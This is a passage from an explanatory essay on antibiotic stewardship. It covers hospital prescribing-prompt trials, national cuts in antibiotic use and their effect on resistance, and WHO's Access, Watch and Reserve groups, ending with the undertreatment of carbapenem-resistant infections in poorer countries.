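The INSPIRE trials tested stewardship prompts, which need no phone call and leave the decision to the doctor. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 59 hospitals belonging to HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the United States. The trial randomly assigned 29 hospitals to the new programme and 30 to ordinary stewardship.

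When a doctor in one of the 29 hospitals ordered a broad-spectrum drug for a pneumonia patient outside intensive care, software estimated the chance that the patient had bacteria requiring it. The underlying model was developed using more than 50 variables, including past infections, recent antibiotics and the hospital's own rate of resistance. The estimate was specific to the drug, so for vancomycin it was the chance of MRSA. If the risk was below 10%, the software recommended a standard antibiotic and offered ceftriaxone with one click. The doctor could override the advice. If the risk was higher, no prompt appeared.

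An expert panel recommended the 10% threshold, and it implies a judgement about harm. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has a resistant infection, $H$ the harm of starting such a patient on a drug that doesn't work, and $c$ the harm of giving a broad-spectrum drug to someone who doesn't need it. The broad drug is the better choice when

$$pH > (1-p)c$$

At $p = 0.1$, the two sides are equal if $H$ is nine times $c$. A doctor who thinks mainly of their own patient will set $c$ much lower than society would, because most of that harm falls on others, and will want the broad drug at a far lower risk. In practice, most patients' risk was far below the threshold. The software classified over 96% of pneumonia patients as low-risk, and fewer than 2% of those later had a culture showing resistant bacteria. At a risk of 2%, the broad drug is worth giving only if $H$ is at least 49 times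 $c$. However, the true risk was probably somewhat higher, because cultures miss some infections and about 14% of patients had no culture taken in the first three days.

The researchers measured use in days of therapy, counting two broad-spectrum drugs given on the same day as two. In the hospitals with prompts, use during the first three days fell from 614 to 429 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days. In the other hospitals, it fell from 633 to 615. The programme cut use by 28.4% after allowing for that background change. The share of patients who received any broad-spectrum antibiotic dropped from 50% to 38% with the programme, and from 51.5% to 50% without it.

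The prompts did not appear to harm patients. In the hospitals with prompts, 6.7% of patients moved to intensive care, compared with 6.9% in the others, and length of stay did not differ significantly. Fewer patients in the hospitals with prompts later needed a switch to a stronger antibiotic. Given the margin of error, the rate of intensive-care transfers could still have risen by up to about a fifth, so the trial is stronger evidence against a large harm than a modest one.

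Much of the gain came before any prompt appeared. Doctors in the prompted hospitals chose a broad-spectrum drug as their first order for 26.1% of patients, compared with 35.5% in the other hospitals. They may have learned from prompts for earlier patients, or from the rest of the programme, which included education, monthly coaching calls and reports on each doctor's prescribing. The trial tested all of these together, so it can't show how well the prompts would work alone.

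The researchers identified pneumonia patients from their discharge records, whatever reason the doctor had entered when ordering the drug, so a false entry would not have improved the result. This guarded against doctors recording a different illness to avoid the prompt, much as some Korean doctors may have recorded bronchitis instead of tonsillitis.

The same approach worked for three other kinds of infection. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024) covered 127,403 patients in the same 59 hospitals, and two later trials took place in 92 hospitals. The table shows the reductions in broad-spectrum antibiotic use compared with ordinary stewardship, as reported by CIDRAP News.

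| Infection | Hospitals | First three days | Rest of the stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 59 | 28% | 22% |
| Urinary tract | 59 | 17% | 11% |
| Skin and soft tissue | 92 | 28% | 23% |
| Abdominal | 92 | 35% | 23% |

The first choice of antibiotic evidently tends to last. Doctors began between 79% and 94% of broad-spectrum treatment in the first three days, so a patient who started on a standard drug usually stayed on one. The INSPIRE team concludes that hospitals should focus more on the first choice and rely less on scaling treatment back later. This conclusion fits the weakness of review in the crossover trial, where more than half of first-day treatment went against guidelines.

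The results don't extend to the woman with suspected sepsis if she is ill enough for intensive care. The prompts appeared only for orders outside intensive care, and the pneumonia trial excluded patients who moved there within two days. For someone that ill, $H$ is much larger, and a 10% risk of choosing the wrong drug may be far too high. The participating hospitals also volunteered, and 79 of the 138 eligible ones declined, so the effect might be smaller in less willing hospitals.

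### When the feedback stops

A university hospital tested whether doctors keep good prescribing habits without supervision. For six months, infectious-disease specialists visited patients on carbapenems at the bedside and discussed the treatment with the patients' doctors. Researchers then followed prescribing for another six months. *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention* reports that a quarter of the 1,825 carbapenem treatments in the study were inappropriate, mostly because a narrower-spectrum drug would have worked. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 11% in the first month of visits, then rose by 14.9%, apparently as soon as the visits ended, cancelling the initial gain.

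This evidence comes from one hospital, and six months of visits may be too short to form a habit. But if doctors were mainly responding to being watched, we would expect a quick relapse. Jenkins and Tamma (2021), in *Thinking Beyond the “Core” Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions*, argue that approval and review share this flaw, because both make the stewardship team responsible for good prescribing when the prescribing doctor should be.

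Removing an approval rule had a less obvious effect in Alberta, Canada, where large urban hospitals ended prior authorization and their other stewardship work in May 2022. Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing*, found that use of the restricted drugs drifted upward, but the change was not statistically significant. Their data ended in February 2023, so they could easily have missed a slow rise. The rule may also have had little effect by the time it ended. In a pilot of review with feedback that began in January 2023, pharmacists judged that 9.8% of patients needed a change in treatment.

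The reductions in the INSPIRE trials lasted through each patient's hospital stay, but the programme was still running at the time. The trials included no period after the prompts were switched off, so they can't show whether the reductions would have continued afterwards. Leaving software running is much cheaper than keeping a team of specialists at the bedside, but the coaching and feedback reports that accompanied the prompts take staff time every month, and hospitals looking for savings may cut those first.

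## Finland, Sweden and Britain: whether resistance fell when prescribing did

Governments and hospitals restrict antibiotics to keep the drugs working, but researchers have mostly judged the restrictions by whether use fell. A country could halve its prescriptions and still have as much resistance as before. Hospital studies don't show conclusively whether restrictions reduce resistance, partly because many hospitals improved hygiene at the same time. Finland, Britain and the Swedish county of Kronoberg offer a clearer test, because doctors in each place sharply cut their use of one kind of antibiotic and laboratories compared bacteria from before and after.

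### Macrolides, sulphonamides and trimethoprim

Finland's use of erythromycin, a macrolide, tripled during the 1980s. Between 1988 and 1990, resistance to it rose from 5% to 13% among group A streptococci, which cause sore throats and skin infections, according to *Erythromycin Resistance in Group A Strep*, a summary for doctors. In 1991 national guidelines advised doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides for skin and respiratory infections outside hospital, and infection specialists campaigned for the change. The advice was voluntary, but most doctors evidently followed it. *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics* (Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues, 1997) reports that macrolide use fell from 2.40 defined daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992, and stayed near that level. Resistance rose from 16.5% in 1992 to 19.0% in 1993, then fell to 8.6%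 by 1996.

Relias Media, which published the summary, considers it highly likely that the lower use caused the fall, though the study could not prove it. A delay of a year or two would be expected if resistant strains become less common gradually. But Finland had no comparison region, and strains of streptococci also spread and decline for other reasons, such as growing immunity among the people they infect. Seppälä and colleagues did not discuss whether resistance to the replacement drugs rose.

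British authorities restricted co-trimoxazole in 1995 because it can occasionally cause severe skin and blood reactions. The drug combines a sulphonamide with another antibiotic, trimethoprim, and had accounted for most sulphonamide prescriptions. These fell from 320,000 in 1991 to 7,000 in 1999, according to *Antibiotic Resistance* (2001), a commentary on the research. Enne and colleagues (2001), in *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK*, compared more than 350 samples of *E. coli* collected at the Royal London Hospital in 1991 with a similar number from 1999. Sulphonamide resistance rose from 39.7% to 46.0%. The rise could be due to chance, but the margin of error makes a fall of more than about one percentage point unlikely.

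Bean, Livermore and colleagues found in *Resistance among Escherichia coli to sulphonamides and other antimicrobials* that resistance at the same hospital was still 45.5% in 2004. Among 2,070 *E. coli* samples from blood infections, resistance to co-trimoxazole still showed no clear trend almost three decades after doctors cut back on the drug.

Doctors in the Swedish county of Kronoberg, which had about 178,000 people, voluntarily avoided prescribing trimethoprim from October 2004 to September 2006 to see whether resistance would fall. Use of the drug, a common treatment for urinary infections, dropped by 85%. Sundqvist and colleagues (2010) found that this only slightly slowed the rise in resistance, as they reported in *Little evidence for reversibility of trimethoprim resistance after a drastic reduction*. In *Within-population distribution of trimethoprim resistance in Escherichia coli*,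 Sundqvist, Granholm and colleagues (2014) examined the bacteria's family tree and found that resistance had increased in one large genetic group of *E. coli* and decreased in another, changes that the steady overall figure did not show.

Finland made the smallest of these cuts, about 40%, but it was the only country where resistance clearly fell afterwards. The size of a cut seems to matter less than what happens to resistant bacteria after use of the drug falls.

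### Why resistance can outlast the drug

Resistance often slows a bacterium's growth. A pump that expels an antibiotic uses energy, and an enzyme whose altered shape protects it from a drug may do its normal job less well. Biologists call this handicap the fitness cost of resistance. It hardly matters while patients are taking the drug, because the drug kills susceptible competitors. When patients stop taking it, susceptible bacteria grow slightly faster than resistant ones and should gradually take over again.

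But resistance may put bacteria at almost no disadvantage. Bacteria usually resist sulphonamides and trimethoprim by acquiring a gene for a spare version of the enzyme that the drug attacks. The original enzyme still works normally when no drug is present, so the cell loses very little. One Health Trust (2010) reports that Sundqvist and colleagues detected no loss of fitness in Kronoberg. *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae* (Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues, 2010) found that the pattern of resistance genes stayed stable despite the huge change in prescribing, which is indirect evidence that the disadvantage is small.

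Bacteria can also stay resistant while regaining the growth rate that resistance took from them. If a mutation protects a cell from a drug but slows one of its enzymes, a second mutation that speeds the enzyme up again, called a compensatory mutation, will spread because its carriers divide faster. Resistant bacteria newly produced in the laboratory often have less efficient enzymes, while those from patients seem to have made up the loss. Bacteria have had plenty of time to do this with drugs that have been in use for decades, which is a reason to restrict new drugs early.

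Resistance genes also travel together on plasmids, so a course of ampicillin, for example, can help preserve resistance to sulphonamides. Bean, Livermore and Hall studied 38 plasmids with the most common sulphonamide-resistance gene in *Plasmids imparting sulfonamide resistance in Escherichia coli*, and found that 33 could copy themselves into other bacteria. When British doctors replaced co-trimoxazole with trimethoprim alone, they may have made matters worse by continuing to select for sulphonamide resistance, because genes for resistance to trimethoprim and sulphonamides often sit side by side on the same piece of DNA. Farmers also kept giving sulphonamides to animals.

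### How fast resistance could fall

A simple model from population genetics shows what these costs imply. Divide the number of resistant bacteria by the number of susceptible ones to get the odds of resistance. If resistant bacteria multiply a little more slowly, the odds shrink by the same proportion every year, so their logarithm falls by a constant amount. With $p_0$ as the resistant share at the start and $p_t$ as the share after $t$ years,

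$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - st$$

Here $s$ is the net disadvantage of resistance per year. If the resistant share starts at 20% (odds of 0.25) and $s$ is 0.1, the odds after five years are $0.25 \times e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.15, which is a share of 13%. If $s$ is 0.02, the share is still 18% after five years.

| Net disadvantage per year | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years | Years until the share halves to 10% |
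|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 17% | 41 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 8% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 1% | 3 |

In Finland, the fall in resistance from 19.0% to 8.6% between 1993 and 1996 corresponds to a net disadvantage for resistant strains of about 0.3 a year. Measuring from 1992 gives a little under 0.2, which is probably fairer because 1993 was the peak. The London figures suggest no disadvantage.

The disadvantage $s$ is a net figure because some use of the drug nearly always continues. It equals $c - a$, where $c$ is the fitness cost and $a$ is the advantage that resistant bacteria get from current antibiotic use. If $c$ is 0.1 and $a$ is 0.3, then $s$ is −0.2, and resistance climbs from 20% to 40% in five years. If doctors halve their use of the drug and $a$ falls in proportion to 0.15, then $s$ is −0.05, and resistance still climbs, but only to 24%. An official who expected resistance to fall would call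 this a failure, although the policy would have prevented most of the increase.

By the same arithmetic, acting early is much better than acting late. At those rates, resistance would take about 16 years to grow from 1% to 20% without the cut in use and 64 years with it. Once resistance has reached 20%, even a complete ban would take eight years to halve it.

The model keeps $s$ fixed, though compensatory mutations can gradually reduce it, and treats the population as closed. In fact, visitors could bring resistant bacteria into Kronoberg from the rest of Sweden, where doctors were still prescribing trimethoprim. The test also lasted only two years, in which a net disadvantage of 0.1 would have reduced a resistant share of 20% only to 17%. The Kronoberg result therefore counts strongly against a quick recovery, but it is weaker evidence about what a nationwide cut lasting twenty years would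 do.

### Letters and payments in England

England has tried to lower antibiotic use nationwide, mostly by influencing general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who write most prescriptions. In the winter of 2014 to 2015, Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues tested a letter from the country's chief medical officer (*Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, 2016). They sent it to 791 practices, chosen at random from more than 1,500 whose prescribing rates were in the top 20% for their area. The letter told doctors that 80% of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics per head than theirs did, and suggested three ways to avoid unnecessary prescriptions (Department of Health, *Innovative trial to tackle unnecessary antibiotic prescribing*, 2016). The team separately randomised which practices received leaflets and posters for patients, so that it could measure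 the effect of each approach on its own.

Practices that received the letter wrote 127 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 patients over six months, compared with 131 in the other practices, according to Oxford Health's *Reducing GP antibiotic prescribing through feedback* (2016). The leaflets and posters made no significant difference. Medical Xpress' *Giving GPs feedback on their prescribing habits can reduce excessive use* (2016) puts the reduction at 3.3%, or more than 73,000 prescriptions, which saved £92,000 in drug costs.

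That is only three or four fewer prescriptions a week for each practice. If the top fifth of practices wrote a quarter of the country's antibiotics, sending all of them the letter would lower national use by less than 1%. But the letter cost very little, didn't require anyone to approve prescriptions, and left doctors free to treat anyone they thought was ill. The randomized control group accounts for the tendency of unusually high rates to fall on their own. The trial lasted only six months and did not measure resistance.

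From 2015 the National Health Service (NHS) also used its Quality Premium to pay clinical commissioning groups, the local bodies that bought health care, for meeting targets that included lower antibiotic prescribing. Payments could reach £5 per patient, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *E. coli resistance on an ‘upward trajectory’*. The money gave these groups a reason to press their local practices, but English GPs gained nothing directly from refusing a prescription, whereas Korean doctors who sold drugs had profited from each one they wrote. This arrangement gives doctors less incentive to withhold an antibiotic from someone who needs it than paying them directly would, though pressure from the groups could still have that effect.

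Shirin Aliabadi and colleagues used an interrupted time series to examine how broad-spectrum prescribing, and resistance in *E. coli* from blood infections, changed between 2013 and 2018. Imperial College London's *Reducing antibiotic use in primary care alone* reports that by the end of the study broad-spectrum prescribing was 57% below the level expected from the earlier trend. The effect on resistance was much smaller. Before the payments began, about 275 of every 1,000 samples were resistant to a broad-spectrum drug. The rate dropped by 5%, or 14 samples per 1,000, when the payments started, then kept rising, but more slowly than before.

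The slower rise fits the model if the cut in use shrank the advantage of resistant bacteria without removing it. The immediate drop is harder to explain, because with a net disadvantage of 0.1 a year, resistant bacteria would take almost nine months to decline that much. People who have just taken a broad-spectrum antibiotic may carry more resistant bacteria for some weeks or months, so fewer courses would quickly mean fewer such people. Or something else may have changed in 2015. The payments covered all of England at once and came just after the trial of letters, so there was no unaffected region for comparison.

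### Fluoroquinolones and *Clostridium difficile*

England's clearest success came from restricting fluoroquinolones, a single class of antibiotics, to control *C. difficile*. Infections fell by roughly 80% after 2006, when hospitals began to follow new national policies. These included better infection control as well as tighter use of antibiotics, especially fluoroquinolones, so the fall alone can't show which measure worked.

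*Effects of control interventions on Clostridium difficile infection in England* (Dingle, Didelot and colleagues, 2017) separates the effect of restricting antibiotics from that of cleaning and isolation. If antibiotic restriction was responsible, infections with fluoroquinolone-resistant strains should have fallen faster than infections with susceptible ones, and this should have happened in several unrelated genetic types. If cleaning and isolation were responsible, both kinds of strain should have spread less from patient to patient, since soap works equally well on both. The team sequenced the bacteria's genomes and used their similarity to judge whether one patient had probably caught the infection from another.

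The results strongly favoured restriction as the explanation. Clinical Pharmacist's *Recent C. difficile reduction in England mostly results from antibiotic stewardship* (2017) explains that almost the whole decline came from the disappearance of fluoroquinolone-resistant strains, while transmission of the others stayed the same or increased. Resistant infections declined in four distinct genetic types, so the result doesn't depend on one strain dying out by chance. Better hygiene may still have prevented other infections, or stopped the susceptible strains from spreading further, but it can't easily explain why the decline was almost entirely in resistant strains.

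Restricting antibiotics works unusually well against *C. difficile* because it usually causes illness after an antibiotic has killed the other gut bacteria that keep it in check. A fluoroquinolone kills those competitors, and a resistant strain can multiply while the drug is still in the gut. When doctors stop prescribing the drug, patients lose that vulnerability and the resistant strain loses its advantage within weeks. Most *E. coli*, by contrast, live harmlessly in healthy people, and a resistant strain can persist in them even when they aren't taking an antibiotic.

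### The British record up to December 2026

Restriction has done less for resistant infections as a whole. The British government set five domestic targets in 2019 and met only one, on antibiotics for farm animals, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe. It had aimed to reduce drug-resistant infections in people by 10% from their 2018 level, but they rose by 13%. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by members of Parliament, finds that the government made "very little progress" on infections in people, though it spent over £560 million on its programme in four years. The targets for 2024 to 2029 are less ambitious, and the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, thinks it is unclear whether meeting some of them would reduce the burden of resistance.

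In England, NHS antibiotic use fell by 10.7% between 2019 and 2025, from 17.8 doses to 15.9, while resistant bloodstream infections rose by 16.8%, from 18,086 to 21,129 (UK Health Security Agency, *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025*, 2026). The annual rise in infections slowed from 9.3% to 3.2% in the latest year, but one year does not establish a trend. The antibiotic figures omit private prescriptions, which accounted for another 0.48 doses in 2025. Private use had fallen by a fifth since 2024, so patients whom the NHS refused antibiotics were not turning to private doctors in growing numbers that year.

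The number of resistant infections can rise while the resistant share, which Enne and Sundqvist measured, falls. Suppose 100,000 people get bloodstream infections and 20% of the infections are resistant, giving 20,000 resistant cases. If an ageing population raises the total to 120,000 while the resistant share falls to 19%, there will be 22,800. Stewardship would have made the drugs slightly more reliable even though the headline count rose. About half of England's resistant cases in 2025 were in people over 74, so ageing probably explains some of the increase. Poverty also matters. The most deprived areas had 44.4 resistant cases per 100,000 people, compared with 30.8 in the least deprived.

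The UK government published its latest assessment on 4 December 2026, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK 5-year action plan for AMR* (2026). Marshall (2026) reports in *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* that the government acknowledges the plan is not yet having the expected impact, despite some progress on prescribing. The European Union has had similar trouble, judging by the title of a Eurosurveillance article, *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030*.

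### Sanitation, governance and the spread of resistant bacteria

If antibiotic use falls and resistant infections still rise, controlling prescriptions may be the wrong priority. Collignon, Beggs and colleagues (2018) make the best-known case for this view in *Anthropological and socioeconomic factors contributing to global antimicrobial resistance*. They compiled resistance rates for 103 countries from 2008 to 2014 into two indices, one for *E. coli* alone and one that also included *Klebsiella* and MRSA. They compared these rates with antibiotic consumption, income, education, health spending, temperature, the quality of government, and infrastructure such as sanitation.

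Countries that used more antibiotics had less resistance, because rich countries tend to buy more of them and also have sewers and clean water. To allow for this, Collignon and colleagues analysed consumption together with other factors in the 73 countries with consumption data. Countries with better infrastructure and better governance had less resistance, while consumption had no statistically significant relationship with either index of resistance. The researchers conclude that lower consumption will not be enough to control resistance, because contagion, the spread of resistant strains and genes, seems to be the dominant factor. Collignon and Beggs (2019) repeat the argument in *Socioeconomic Enablers for Contagion* and complain that researchers often neglect contagion.

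The mechanism is plausible. A resistance gene that arises once can reach thousands of people if sewage carries it into a river they drink from. Poor sanitation also causes diarrhoea, which people treat with antibiotics, so it increases both the spread of resistance and the selection pressure for it.

But the analysis can't show that consumption matters little. Sales data for poor countries are unreliable and miss many informal purchases, and such errors tend to make a real relationship look weaker. Governance may also be partly a measure of antibiotic misuse. A well-run state can make pharmacies ask for prescriptions, as Chile did for a few years and Venezuela did not, so holding governance constant removes some of the effect of bad prescribing. Measuring total doses also fails to distinguish a needed course of penicillin from a needless course of a fluoroquinolone. For the broader index,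 the p-value for consumption was 0.07, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance, which is weak grounds for concluding that consumption has no effect.

Poor countries more often test for resistance only after treatment has failed, which overstates how common resistance is. Some of the apparent effect of bad sanitation on resistance could come from this sampling bias.

Allel, Day and colleagues (2023) used an approach similar to the 2018 analysis but found that countries where people used more antibiotics had more resistance in the bacteria that WHO ranks as most dangerous, according to One Health Trust (2023). They also found links between antibiotic use in farm animals and resistance in people. Their study has some of the same weaknesses because it also compares countries, but it shows that the 2018 finding of no link to consumption depends on the choice of data and method.

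A government considering a restriction needs to know what happens when a country changes its antibiotic use, and neither study follows a country through such a change. The Finnish, British and Swedish studies do, and in them the outcome depended heavily on the drug and the bacterium. Spread and selection also amplify each other. A resistant strain that reaches a new town spreads further if many people there are taking the drug, and heavy use raises resistance more if strains pass easily between people. England already has good sanitation, so it has less to gain from improving it than India or Pakistan, where better sewers and clean water could prevent many of the illnesses for which people now buy antibiotics over the counter.

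## Reserved antibiotics and the patients who go without them

National totals of antibiotic use count a day of amoxicillin the same as a day of a last-resort drug, so a country can lower its total while using more of the drugs it most needs to protect. In 2017 WHO created its Access, Watch and Reserve groups so that officials could track which antibiotics are used as well as how much. Researchers have also used the groups to help estimate how many people need a protected drug and never receive it.

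### The three groups and the 70% target

Access drugs, such as amoxicillin, are first or second choices for common infections, and WHO wants them available and affordable in every country. Watch drugs, such as ceftriaxone, work against a wider range of bacteria and are more likely to encourage resistance, so WHO recommends them for a limited number of conditions. Reserve drugs, such as ceftazidime-avibactam, are last resorts against bacteria that resist several other drugs. *Progress towards antibiotic use targets in eight high-income countries* sets out these criteria. WHO also lists products it advises against, mostly fixed combinations of antibiotics such as ofloxacin with tinidazole.

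The list ranks drugs, but a clinician still has to judge the patient. Meropenem and ceftriaxone are both Watch drugs, so the list doesn't show which one to give a woman with suspected sepsis. Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is inappropriate even if the drug is in the Access group. WHO gives advice on particular infections in a separate guide, *The WHO AWaRe (Access, Watch, Reserve) antibiotic book*.

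An expert committee revises the list every two years. According to WHO's *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025* (2025), the committee classified 25 more products or types of product at its May 2025 meeting. It put only one, aztreonam-avibactam, in the Reserve group and advised against 14. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a non-profit organisation that develops antibiotics, had asked the committee to change the definition of a Reserve drug so that it depended on resistance to all the safe first-line treatments and took account of which drugs a country has. GARDP (2025) argued that low use of Reserve drugs in poorer countries often reflects a lack of access rather than good stewardship. The committee agreed that the definition needed work but left it unchanged and asked for a review in time for its 2027 meeting.

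In 2024 the UN General Assembly agreed that Access drugs should make up at least 70% of human antibiotic use worldwide by 2030. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Research Shows Many Countries Overuse Antibiotics That Promote Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that the share was 52% in 2022 across 60 reporting countries and territories. Only 19 of them had reached 70%.

A percentage target is easy to monitor but can reward the wrong change. Suppose a country uses 10 defined daily doses of Access drugs and 10 of Watch drugs per 1,000 inhabitants per day. It could raise the Access share to 70% by replacing four of the Watch doses with Access doses, or by adding a little over 13 doses of needless amoxicillin. A country where hardly anyone can get antibiotics could also meet the target.

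### How much each country needs

In *Estimating optimal levels of WHO Access, Watch, Reserve (AWaRe) antibiotic use* (The Lancet Public Health, July 2026), Cook, Cooper and colleagues estimated how much of each group a country needs. They sorted 186 countries and territories into four clusters with similar social conditions, infections and resistance. In each cluster, they used the places with both low antibiotic use and few deaths from infection as benchmarks to estimate how many doses every other member should need, given its burden of infection. They based the need for Reserve drugs on the burden of resistant infections, and the need for Watch drugs on the number of infections for which WHO's guide recommends one. They assigned the remaining doses to Access drugs.

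By this method, the world needed 43 billion daily doses of antibiotics in 2019, or about 15 per 1,000 inhabitants per day, and 77% of them should have been Access drugs. Of the 67 countries and territories for which the team had sales data, 48 (72%) exceeded their estimated need for antibiotics overall, and 66 (99%) exceeded it for Watch drugs. But 36 (54%) used fewer Reserve drugs than they were estimated to need, and 28 (42%) used fewer Access drugs. Overuse was most common in the richest cluster, where 33 of 38 countries exceeded their estimated total, compared with 15 of the other 29.

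These estimates depend heavily on the benchmarks. If a benchmark country has few deaths because it has good hospitals, a neighbour without them may need more antibiotics than the method estimates. If the benchmark countries overprescribe, the estimates for their whole cluster are too high. The Access figure is the least certain of the three because any error in the total or in the other two groups carries over into it. The finding on Watch drugs is more reliable, since even a fairly large error would be unlikely to erase an excess in 66 of 67 places.

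Koen Pouwels, one of the researchers, says in City St George's *Many countries overusing powerful antibiotics* that a country can't work out from a 70% target how much of each group of antibiotics it needs. The new estimates give those amounts, but a country could match its estimate exactly while half its antibiotics go to people with colds and many people with pneumonia get none.

India overuses antibiotics, yet most Indians with the most resistant infections probably never get a drug that works. The country's estimated need was between 9.9 and 14.7 doses, and it used 18.3, according to The Pioneer's *Almost all countries overuse antibiotics, contributing to drug resistance* (2026). Watch drugs accounted for 9.3 of the 18.3 and Access drugs for only 4.5.

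### Carbapenem-resistant infections in eight countries

When Gram-negative bacteria resist carbapenems such as meropenem, only a few drugs still work, and nearly all of them are in the Reserve group. *Estimated undertreatment of carbapenem-resistant Gram-negative bacterial infections* (Mishra, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025), a GARDP study, compared the number of these infections in 2019 with the number of treatment courses sold.

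The researchers estimated the number of infections from deaths, because nobody counts the infections directly. They took modelled estimates of deaths in each country and excluded some deaths caused by infections that other drugs could probably have treated, which left 478,790. They assumed that 32% of such infections are fatal, which implies about 1.5 million infections. Hospitals and pharmacies in the eight countries had bought 103,647 courses of suitable drugs, enough for 6.9% of the patients.

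| Country | Estimated infections | Courses bought | Share of patients covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 50,830 | 7,572 | 14.9% |
| Mexico | 37,775 | 5,634 | 14.9% |
| India | 1,066,316 | 83,468 | 7.8% |
| South Africa | 23,657 | 1,645 | 7.0% |
| Pakistan | 117,629 | 4,124 | 3.5% |
| Bangladesh | 83,276 | 802 | 1.0% |
| Brazil | 100,906 | 363 | 0.4% |
| Kenya | 15,830 | 39 | 0.2% |

The weakest number is the 32% death rate, which comes from treated adults, mainly in richer countries. Untreated patients die more often, so the same number of deaths would imply fewer infections. When the team raised the rate to 60% and used the lowest plausible number of deaths, coverage rose to 14.2%. It reached 16.4% when they also allowed for more unrecorded sales. Brazil's 363 courses for about 210 million people look so low that the sales data may have missed some hospital purchases. But the team also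 assumed that every course went to a patient who needed it, which surely overstates coverage. Although GARDP has an interest in showing that the world needs more antibiotics, even in its most cautious estimate five patients in six go without a suitable drug.

India can overuse antibiotics and still have a shortage, partly because the missing drugs would add so little to total use. If each of the 983,000 untreated patients needed ten daily doses, treating them all would add about 0.02 doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day to the 18.3 that Indians already use. India could cut its total by a fifth and still treat all these patients.

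### Why patients don't get the drug

Mishra and colleagues list likely causes but had no data on how much each contributes. Other evidence gives some idea.

Many patients are never diagnosed because they don't reach a hospital with the laboratory needed to confirm carbapenem resistance. In *Mortality and cost of therapy of carbapenem susceptible vs resistant Gram-negative infections*, Bansal, Vijay and colleagues (2026) followed patients at 20 large Indian hospitals with good laboratories between 2022 and 2025. Roughly half of those with carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* received one of the two main treatments, compared with an estimated 7.8% for the whole country in 2019. Supplies may have improved since then, but the size of the gap suggests that reaching a well-equipped hospital makes treatment much more likely.

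Sometimes a correctly diagnosed patient still can't get the drug because it isn't on the market. Companies must register a medicine in each country before they can sell it there, and GARDP (2025) reports that they register most new antibiotics in only a handful of wealthy countries. None of the eight countries recorded any purchases of meropenem-vaborbactam, one of the newer Reserve drugs. A study in Laos found no Reserve drugs in the country, according to *Mitigating inequitable access to appropriate antibiotics in low- and middle-income countries*.

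Other patients cannot afford the drugs. In the hospitals that Bansal and colleagues studied, antibiotics cost $420 per patient for carbapenem-resistant *E. coli*, about two months of average income in India, and $211 for susceptible strains. Both figures are based on government-scheme prices, which are generally lower than those on the open market. Many families cannot afford even the $211 treatment, so lower prices for Reserve drugs would solve only part of the problem.

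Deliberate restriction is probably the least important direct reason that patients in these countries go without Reserve antibiotics. People posing as customers in Pakistan bought Reserve drugs without a prescription on most attempts. Abdul Ghafur, an infectious-disease doctor in Chennai, told the BBC that most Indian hospitals don't require a specialist to approve antibiotic prescriptions, and that people who can afford last-resort drugs often overuse them (BBC's *Deadly superbugs thrive as access to antibiotics falters in India*). Restriction may do more harm indirectly. If hospitals in rich countries restrict a new drug, its maker earns little there and has less money and less reason to register it in Kenya.

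### Deaths for lack of ordinary antibiotics

Many more patients die for lack of a cheap Access drug. Laxminarayan and colleagues (2016) estimated that universal access to antibiotics would prevent 445,000 pneumonia deaths a year among children under five in 101 countries, 75% of the total. *Estimates of the global, regional, and national morbidity, mortality, and aetiologies* attributed 30% of young children's deaths from lower respiratory infections in 2016 to lack of treatment, with a range from 14% to 44%. The two models evidently rest on different assumptions about how many of these children an antibiotic would save, but even the lower estimate means a very large number of deaths.

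That study also estimated that doctors would have to treat 3,200 children with lower respiratory infections to prevent one death. Most of the others would recover anyway or have a virus, but every course would select for resistance. The choice is easy for a parent, because the drug is cheap and the child might be the one in 3,200. A health ministry has to weigh that child's life against a small increase in resistance from each of the other 3,199 courses, and nobody can measure that increase well.

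In a trial in Niger between 2014 and 2017, health workers gave azithromycin, a Watch drug, twice a year to every child under five in some communities, whether or not the child was ill. *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development* reports that deaths from all causes were 18% lower there than in communities that received a placebo. In Malawi the same programme lowered deaths by 9%. Treating healthy children with a Watch drug breaks almost every rule of stewardship, but where so many children die young, the benefit is large enough that a ban is hard to defend.

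The UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance* (2024) states that lack of access to antimicrobials and diagnostic tests kills more people than resistance does. But the two totals overlap. When a Kenyan patient dies of a carbapenem-resistant infection that an unavailable drug would have cured, both resistance and lack of access caused the death.

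### Conservation first or access first

People who put conservation first point out that a last-resort drug has no replacement if it fails. Resistance also persisted in London and Kronoberg long after doctors cut their use of the older drugs, so a mistake with a new one might be permanent. Poor countries would suffer most, because they have more infections and fewer alternatives. If Reserve drugs became cheap in places that can't control their sale, pharmacies might sell them for coughs.

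GARDP and others who put access first reply that keeping a drug effective saves no one if patients can't get it. They also argue that treating a resistant infection with the wrong drug encourages further resistance, and that a patient who stays ill longer has more time to pass the bacteria on. The Indian figures support them on volume, since the patients who need Reserve drugs would use very little.

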